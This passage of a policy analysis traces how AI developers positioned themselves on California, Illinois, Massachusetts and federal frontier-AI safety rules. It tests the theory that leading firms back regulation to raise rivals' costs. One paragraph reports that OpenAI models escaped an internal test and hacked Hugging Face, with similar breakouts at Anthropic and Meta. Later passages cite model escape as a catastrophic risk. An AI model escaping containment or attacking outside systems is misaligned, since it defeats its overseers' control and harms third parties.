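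OpenAI did not take a formal position on the bill, but it tried to limit what California could require. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had committed to both, so it would have complied without doing anything more. Meta had refused to sign the European code and would have needed a federal agreement to get the same treatment, which would have given OpenAI a small advantage. But Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, which a company hoping to burden new competitors would not do.

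Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear in the committee's register of supporters and opponents. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. That change would have extended the full duties to smaller developers, and it came closer than any other request in the debate to raising rivals' costs. However, the trade groups may mainly have wanted an argument against the bill.

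Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

### Rank against the record

The table sets the positions beside two rankings for August 2024 and the Epoch index for mid-2025.

| Developer | Epoch rank, August 2024 | Arena rank, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Epoch rank, mid-2025 | SB 53 |
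|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 | Opposed | 1 | No formal position; sought an alternative way to comply |
| Google | 1 | 3 | Opposed | 2 | None registered |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | Support if amended, then cautious support | 3 | Supported |
| xAI | 2 | 4 | Musk supported | 4 | None registered |
| Meta | 6 | 5 | Opposed | 6 | None registered |
| Microsoft | 7 | – | Opposed | 7 | None registered |

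Neither 2024 ranking predicts the positions on SB 1047. In Arena's order, opponents and supporters alternate from first place to fifth. The Epoch index could not reliably separate the developers that month, but many people considered OpenAI the leader because of ChatGPT. OpenAI opposed the bill, while the owner of a late entrant backed it. In 2025 OpenAI had the top model on the index and tried to avoid new state duties, while Anthropic, which was measurably behind in the middle of that year, supported them. In both years, the critics' theory predicts the opposite of what these developers did.

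A result based on six companies depends on recording each company's position correctly, and the companies' own letters are safer evidence than published lists or official registers. The appendix to *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, by Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), lists OpenAI as a supporter of SB 1047, although OpenAI's letter has "OPPOSE" in its subject line. A reader relying on that list would count OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk in favour and Google, Meta and Microsoft against, and might conclude that the most advanced AI companies supported the bill. Official registers can also be out of date. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53 after the September amendments.

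### Does incidence do better?

SB 1047 put its costs on the largest developers and exempted small ones, which explains most of the opposition to it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft therefore had reason to fight the bill whatever their rank in the capability race. Meta's open models gave it another reason.

The burden of complying with SB 1047 does not explain why Anthropic and Musk took a different view from OpenAI and Google, because the bill would have applied to their companies as well. Low compliance costs can't explain Anthropic's support either, since OpenAI and Google had similar safety plans by then. The compliance burden explains companies' positions on SB 53 even less well. If Anthropic was right that SB 53 mostly required what OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already did, it would have cost them very little, and the theory of raising rivals' costs implies that they should have welcomed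 a law that made less careful competitors catch up.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, thought companies feared the bill's liability provisions because "liability is alien to tech." His view fits the 2024 letters, in which even Anthropic worried about the state's power to act before any harm occurred. But SB 53 had no comparable liability provisions and still did not win over any of the 2024 opponents. They resisted it less openly, so a bill's strictness seems to have affected how hard they fought but not whether they would support a state law. Of the six, only Anthropic became more supportive as the rules became milder.

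The AI Now Institute blamed the change on political opportunism, noting that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against SB 1047 in fifteen months. But OpenAI wrote its letter under President Biden, whose administration had issued an order on AI safety, so the change came before Washington turned against regulation.

Companies may also have resisted SB 53 because even a law that cost little to comply with could encourage other states to pass stricter ones. Some states later required audits. Concern about stricter laws would explain why OpenAI wanted California to accept a federal or European commitment as compliance, though Anthropic faced the same risk and accepted it.

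OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, after two of its models escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hacks and that Wiener said the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 might have required a report, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

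OpenAI now called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company was at or near the front of the capability race both when it resisted the law and when it asked for a stronger one. The hacks explain the timing of this change much better than its rank does, but it is unclear whether they changed the company's view of the danger or made opposing regulation harder to defend.

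## State audit laws in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

California legislators twice tried to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, and amendments removed the requirement from the second. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then took up the same requirement. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the same position on it in Illinois but different positions in Massachusetts.

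### The audit that New York dropped

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's Assembly, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state initially passed an audit requirement, but negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry. The final law, from December 2025, closely follows SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both California and New York.

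New York still requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, treats this as a statement of the developer's own policy, so the developer still decides how much outside checking there is. In other respects, New York went further than California. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million.

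The NYU centre blames the industry for the audit's removal but names no company, so the removal isn't evidence of any particular developer's stance. Both leaders and followers in the capability race had reasons to want the audit removed.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois legislators announced SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 13 May 2026. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

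The law has the same two thresholds as SB 53: 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning, and $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. A company above the compute threshold is a frontier developer. If it is also above the revenue threshold, it is a "large frontier developer," and only these companies need an audit. The first audits are due from January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

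Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Once a year it must hire an auditor, who may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer's payment to the auditor can't depend on the result.

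Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported SB 315, says that AI companies currently "grade their own homework" (quoted in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). The bill requires an outside auditor, but the company still writes much of the standard it is audited against. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and does not judge whether the framework is good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this relatively modest and points out that several laboratories' frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" ask outside experts for input.

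Under the Illinois law, as in New York, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to replace a 72-hour deadline with 15 days, but it later endorsed the Illinois law with its 72-hour deadline.

### The amendments and the endorsements

Anthropic helped shape the bill. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, attributes the May amendments to requests and recommendations from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Wisor's group and Senate Republicans, but does not say who asked for which changes. The amendments delayed some duties from 2027 to 2028, specified who could be an auditor and what an audit should contain, protected proprietary information, and clarified that the law created no civil liability. They also expanded what a framework must contain and required large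 developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees.

Most of these changes made the law cheaper to comply with or more predictable for every developer it covered. The fees and statements raised costs for all large developers. If Anthropic was trying to burden its rivals, the rule on auditors' qualifications is the change most likely to have served that purpose. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, and Anthropic may find one more easily because it has years of experience with outside testing. But Senate Republicans had their own reason to want the rule. Their leader complained in committee that nothing in the original bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

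OpenAI's support is more surprising, since it had opposed SB 1047, which also included annual audits, and had tried to limit what SB 53 could require of it. It testified for the Illinois bill, SB 315, and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. MultiState credits part of the bill's success to a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, presumably OpenAI.

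OpenAI's explanation is that matching state laws can add up to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism." Its chief of global affairs, Lehane, told WIRED that the company's policy work now centred on passing a series of similar state laws. A year earlier, he had asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments in place of compliance with California's law. SB 315 allows something similar in Illinois, where the state may treat a developer as compliant if it follows a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. OpenAI seems to have always wanted one set of rules but changed its mind about where they could come from.

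OpenAI had endorsed audits in Illinois three months before it asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, so the Hugging Face hacks probably sped up a change in its position that had already begun.

Supporting SB 315 was not much of a burden, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules and companies' own policies, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For a developer that already complied in California and New York, the audit was the main new duty, and it was more than a year away.

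### The liability bill

OpenAI also backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. It later said it had never supported the liability shield. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wanted only other parts of the bill, but it was reasonable to assume that OpenAI supported the shield, because the shield was the bill's central clause and OpenAI had not publicly objected to it.

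Judging by SB 3444 and the other bills, OpenAI seems to have worried more about liability than about audits. It opposed SB 1047, under which courts could have awarded damages, and endorsed SB 315 once its sponsors had added audits and ruled out new civil liability. This fits Sunny Gandhi's explanation of the California fight, that companies feared liability most. That explanation has little to do with rank, because a limit on liability helps any developer whose model might cause a disaster. Such a limit also lowers rivals' costs as well as the company's own, while the critics' theory predicts the opposite.

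### Opposing a bill through a trade association

Trade associations, rather than any large developer, led the public opposition to SB 315. They included NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. The first three argued that an audit duty was premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

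Google and Meta have long belonged to both NetChoice and the CCIA, and Google has also backed the Chamber of Progress. Member companies pay dues and have a say in an association's positions, and its lobbyists testify and write letters in the association's name. A company can therefore help fund the campaign against a bill without signing an opposition letter of its own, while saying nothing about the bill or even praising its aims.

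Illinois lets people and organisations file witness slips, short forms that register them for or against a bill before a committee hears it. Filing is optional, so a company can let an association oppose a bill on its behalf without filing a slip itself.

An association's letter doesn't show what each member thinks, but Google later stated its own position in Massachusetts. *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Google objected to a similar proposal there in September because no testing standards existed yet. The associations had made much the same argument in Illinois, so Google probably agreed with them in May, though it might have tolerated the Illinois law, which was milder than the Massachusetts proposal. There is no comparable evidence for Meta.

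A coalition of smaller companies, the American Innovators Network, also objected. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, though start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue would not need an audit. Kudon had a better point about companies that build on open models. Because the law counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, a small company that adapts a very large open model could qualify as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would still not need an audit.

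### Evaluations every four months

The Massachusetts proposal is stricter because outsiders would judge the models themselves. It started as part of a $575 million economic development package. An amendment dated 23 July added the outside reviews (Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026)), and senators passed the package (Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026)).

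A large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would have to cover its public models and any materially more capable internal model, and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. The developer would then hire an independent evaluator within 30 days, and evaluations could be no more than 120 days apart.

The evaluator could use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would assess each type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research, then publish its findings, including whether it disagreed with the developer's own report. The state could not use those findings to halt development, so this is an evaluation rule, not a licensing rule.

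The table compares the three states.

| | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review required | None | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and evaluation of models |
| How often | – | Once a year | Audit once a year; evaluation at least every 120 days |
| What the outsider judges | – | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | The same, plus the danger of the models and the quality of the risk report |
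| Reviews start | – | January 2028 | January 2027 |

A developer would face about four outside reviews a year in Massachusetts and one in Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it (Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

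### Why the developers split

On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. It asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois and warned that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). It also argued that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. It later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments.

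The complaint about fragmentation is consistent with what OpenAI had said in Illinois. The complaint about delay is weaker, because the amendment does not require companies to hold a release until an evaluation is finished. Evaluations would still take staff time, and a bad report just before a launch might embarrass a company into postponing it.

Google's objection about standards is a good argument for starting evaluations later, as Illinois did, but not for having none. The proposal requires the attorney general to publish qualification standards for evaluators, but allows a year after the law takes effect to do so. Evaluations could start in January 2027, before those standards were ready.

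Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (quoted by Ryan). Encode and the Secure AI Project also backed it. Anthropic had told the NTIA in 2023 that outside testing should be a legal condition of release. Its support for the proposal was closer to that position, its earliest on record, than its more cautious letters on SB 1047 were.

Anthropic may also have liked the proposal because it resembled its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a federal draft that would override some state laws but also relies on independent evaluators. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Anthropic said it had been promoting these ideas to federal and state lawmakers since June. A company that helps write a rule can make it fit its own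 practices, which was also the worry about Microsoft's licensing blueprint in 2023.

Anthropic's employees also supported the cause with donations. In August, they gave nearly $10,000 to Ron Mariano, Speaker of the Massachusetts House, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, one of the six legislators negotiating the final bill (NewBostonPost, *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000*, 2026). By late October, their gifts to candidates and committees in the state exceeded $64,000 (Beale, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, 2026). These were personal donations, so they are evidence of what people at Anthropic wanted and only indirect evidence of the company's stance.

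The proposal was still undecided in early December 2026. The House had passed its own version of the package, without AI rules, by 148 votes to 2, and the two chambers had been negotiating since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the bill will die if the chambers do not finish negotiating by 5 January. Michlewitz has said legislators might not complete all the bills under negotiation, but his Senate counterpart is optimistic.

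### Rank in the two fights

The next table uses the Epoch index for 30 June 2026, which falls between the passage of SB 315 and the Massachusetts vote. A dash marks a developer with no known position of its own.

| Developer | Rank, mid-2026 | SB 315, Illinois | Massachusetts proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | Supported | Opposed |
| Anthropic | 2 | Supported | Supported |
| Google | 3 | – (member of groups that opposed it) | Opposed |
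| Meta | 4 | – (member of groups that opposed it) | – |

Illinois fits the critics' theory better than either California bill does. The two top developers supported an audit duty, while groups that included the next two, Google and Meta, opposed it. The fit is less impressive because Google and Meta were within the index's margin of error of the top.

Anthropic and OpenAI then split over the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic praised and OpenAI tried to replace. The two companies were almost exactly level on Epoch AI's index, and they swapped first place when Epoch re-estimated it in September. Anthropic, the new leader, backed the stricter rule, as the theory predicts, but its lead seems too small to explain the split, and it had also supported SB 53 in 2025, when it was measurably behind. OpenAI's two positions make more sense if there is a limit to how strict a rule it would accept.

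### Who pays above $500 million

The Illinois audit is hard to describe as a way to keep newcomers out, because an entrant can grow to $500 million in annual revenue before it needs an auditor. Kudon replied that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. He may be right that more companies will cross the line, but a company with that much revenue is no longer the struggling start-up that critics usually have in mind. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the revenue test will matter more as the computing test excludes fewer developers.

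Large followers get no such exemption. The threshold counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large technology company with a frontier model is covered even if it earns almost nothing from AI. Meta and Google easily exceed the threshold, as would Microsoft if it trained a large enough model. Among the eight developers, Mistral and Cohere are the most likely to fall outside the law, and they would gain slightly if the audit raised the leaders' costs. Stigler's theory does not easily explain a law that exempts outsiders from costs it imposes on established firms.

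The remaining explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to burden Google and Meta, is implausible as a plan to drive them out because the sums are too small. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest covered company 1% of its revenue, and the largest fine for a first violation, $1 million, would cost it 0.2%. Either amount would be trivial for Google, far below the half of profits that drove out the follower in the earlier two-firm example. An audit that costs every developer roughly the same is also a larger burden for OpenAI and Anthropic, relative to their size, than for Google.

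The content of the audits could still favour some developers over others. SB 315 may burden careful developers more, because a company that makes precise safety promises gives its auditor more to check than one that makes vague promises. The Massachusetts evaluations would reduce this burden relative to less careful rivals, because the evaluator would judge the danger of the models whatever the developer had promised. If Anthropic's commitments are more exact than its rivals', it has a commercial reason to prefer the Massachusetts rule, although it would also have to let outsiders publicly dispute its risk reports every four months.

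## The federal proposals and the White House accord of 2026

While state legislators argued about audits, the largest developers published their own plans for federal regulation. A company's own plan gives a fuller picture of what it wants than its position on someone else's bill, because the company chose every clause. It also commits the company to less, since no legislature was about to vote on it. The plans from the summer of 2026 differ most on whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release.

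### Three plans from June

OpenAI published its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), first, on 2 June. It would require the most capable models to undergo pre-release testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not "approve or block deployments." If CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing a test, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an auditor every year, as in Illinois. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful models that companies use only internally and track how much AI was speeding up its own development.

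In exchange, OpenAI wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks. It presented the California, New York and Illinois laws as the foundation for the federal law, so preemption would replace rules OpenAI already had to follow with similar ones and add federal testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* adds that no state can fully match the expertise and access that such testing needs.

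Anthropic published its plan eight days later, with an essay in which its chief executive, Amodei, worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. The plan would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it, including any disagreement. Massachusetts senators adopted much the same scheme in July. Anthropic also wanted "a way to block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

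Many readers took this as a request for a powerful regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compared the views of three chief executives, described an agency that could block releases from its first day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, also described Anthropic's regulator as able to block releases, unlike OpenAI's evaluator.

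The framework itself is more tentative, and sets out options for legislators. An agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, prohibit further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But legislators could instead require the agency to sue for each of these remedies, and bar it from acting on its own view of the risk. Anthropic suggested they might start with a lighter version and revisit it later. Anthropic asked for more government power than OpenAI did, but its wording could also fit a fairly weak law.

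The framework covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the California and Illinois laws. The spending test would cover a developer that invests heavily but earns little from AI, so Meta and xAI could both expect to be covered. Mistral and Cohere would probably be exempt, as under the Illinois audit law.

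Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. FARO would be modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards.

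An auditor would check once a year whether the developer had kept to that framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the report became final, and only FARO would receive it. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described these audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

The proposal closely resembles the Illinois law that Google's trade associations had opposed a month earlier. Under both, auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework. The main differences are that Illinois makes the audit compulsory and requires developers to publish a redacted report. Google may therefore have objected to the Illinois audit less because standards were missing than because of who would see the results. Google did allow that FARO might later require tougher audits that examine the models themselves.

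Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a version of the same idea. Axios reports that it would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could become conditions for selling a model. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it, and an Anthropic co-founder called it "excellent." Their praise shows only limited agreement, because nobody had yet written the rules that would cost these companies money.

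Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. A country or company that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. OpenAI was thus willing to let an international body withhold access, but not to let CAISI stop an American release. These positions are consistent if Altman expected the forum to discipline mostly foreign developers. It would then work much like an export control and raise foreign rivals' costs.

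### Meta and the developers without a plan

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected review before release in an essay published on 10 August. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policy statements of five companies, reports his argument that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He proposed that developers give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials would see a model earlier than under OpenAI's plan but have no formal say in its release. The essay does not mention external audits.

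Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board would approve the company's safety criteria and check whether its releases met them. Meta also announced that it would open the weights of two models, Muse Glimmer and a version of Muse Spark 1.2, although its most capable models are proprietary.

Zuckerberg's other requests suited Meta. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that faster approval of data centres could help the company rent out computing power, and that looser limits on training data would help it defend against lawsuits by writers and artists. He also wanted legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer gains most from distillation when its rivals' models are better than its own, so this request is the clearest case in the 2026 plans of a trailing developer asking for what it needs.

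Microsoft published no comparable plan in 2026. Pielemeier and colleagues mostly rely on Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, which asked for licences for both models and data centres. Its executives have since spoken only in general terms. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said that "there is no path forward without regulation" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Such statements don't show whether Microsoft would still accept licensing.

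xAI has no known plan either. Musk praised Hassabis's proposal, but praise for an outline with no fixed duties is not a stance on a rule. Cohere was more hostile to the whole exercise, and Pielemeier and colleagues cite one of its blog posts as an example of competitors pushing back against the calls for regulation. Mistral has no known position on American federal rules.

The table gives each developer's most detailed plan. A dash marks a question on which the developer has no known position.

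| Developer | Who tests | Who can block a release | Audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | A federal agency, perhaps only through a court | Public review of the developer's risk reports | Preempt only if the federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's plan |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI before release, and certified assessors periodically | Nobody outside the company | Compulsory, once a year | Preempt those on frontier safety |
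| Google, June 2026 | The developer, which attests to FARO | Nobody at first, though FARO's rules could become binding | Voluntary, once a year, confidential | Federal government should lead; no explicit request to preempt |
| Meta, August 2026 | The developer, with early access for the government | Nobody outside the company | None proposed | – |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Internal and outside experts | A licensing agency | Outside testing as part of the licence | – |
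| xAI | – | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | – | – |

Secondary sources differ on whether OpenAI addressed giving CAISI the power to halt a release. Pielemeier and colleagues write that the company did not, but they were working from other OpenAI documents. OpenAI's June blueprint rules out that power.

### The letter on open-weight models

In July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published an open letter defending open-weight models. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that the letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, and soon had more than 50. OpenAI, Google and Cohere joined, with Anthropic the one major exception.

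The signatories argued that open models make the American AI economy more competitive. They also warned against the misappropriation of American models, including by distillation, and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of restrictions on open models. Amodei replied that he agreed about access and competition. His priority was a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models nearly level with American ones.

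Cohere has the most obvious stake in the letter's argument, since it releases open models and sells to businesses that want control over their software. Its co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that without such control AI would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control." OpenAI and Google sell mainly closed models, but they gave up little by signing because the letter did not oblige anyone to release weights. Meta's signature is in tension with Zuckerberg's request a few weeks later for legal protection for distillation. He could consistently hold that some distillation is theft and some is fair, but Meta had an interest in defining fair distillation broadly.

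Rank does not explain who signed. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level that summer, but OpenAI signed and Anthropic refused. Cohere, which trailed both, also signed. Anthropic's refusal is more revealing than any of the signatures because it left the company isolated. The refusal is consistent with concern about models that nobody can withdraw after release, and also with the commercial interest of a developer whose own models are closed.

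### The White House accord

By September the leaders were asking for more than testing. On the 12th, Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published the next day, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, welcomed the companies' calls for regulation. He wanted independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could bind all of them.

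The White House acted first, with a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists three of the accord's four steps. Each company would strengthen its internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories left open whether the steps should later become law.

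Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) noted that day that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

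The signatories included leaders, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and followers, such as xAI. The Associated Press does not name Microsoft, Mistral or Cohere as signatories, but every signatory it does name attended a meeting at the White House, so a company's absence from the list may only mean that it was not at the meeting.

Agreement this broad says very little about any one company. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be serious about outside audits or merely to want good publicity. The observer should revise that judgment according to

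odds after signing = odds before × (chance a serious developer signs ÷ chance an unserious one signs).

If a serious developer would certainly sign and an unserious one would sign a quarter of the time, a signature raises the probability that the developer is serious from 50% to 80%. If both kinds of developer would certainly sign, the probability stays at 50%.

The accord was close to the second case. The Associated Press reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Refusing meant publicly snubbing the president a few months after his administration had restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a developer that disliked audits had good reason to sign.

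Europe's code of practice was also voluntary, but it divided companies. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI accepted only one chapter. The code's measures were specific and tied to an enforceable law, so signing it had consequences. Both companies later signed the accord, which contained little that was specific enough for a company to refuse.

The accord also hid disagreements the companies had expressed elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a compulsory audit in Illinois. Google was telling Massachusetts legislators the same month that testing standards did not exist. Zuckerberg's signature is slightly more informative than the others, because his August essay had left out external audits. He spoke to reporters at the White House about bringing in external auditors, so Meta seems willing to have them when no law requires it.

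### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates who usually side with Anthropic were angry about it. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July.

Anthropic's draft would have independent evaluators check developers' models, but the evaluators would certify themselves. They would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

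To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to reach the scale of death or damage that California's SB 53 sets for a catastrophic risk, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and state legislatures and courts could not do so on grounds of catastrophic risk.

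The table sets the draft beside Anthropic's own June framework and the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards; licensing worth exploring | Certify themselves | Must meet standards and hold a licence |
| Stopping a model | Several options, one of them a lawsuit | Court order only, on narrow grounds | Emergency powers for a new official in the Commerce Department |
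| State laws on frontier safety | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strict as the framework | Preempted, along with states' power to suspend a model | Preempted |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." In its June framework, Anthropic had already warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Neither safeguard seems to have been adopted in October.

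Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale. He thought the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. The draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so it could not tighten the rules later. With state laws no longer in force, only Congress could have tightened them.

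Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had better provisions on companies' security, and it covered models that escape containment and AI that automates research. But he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

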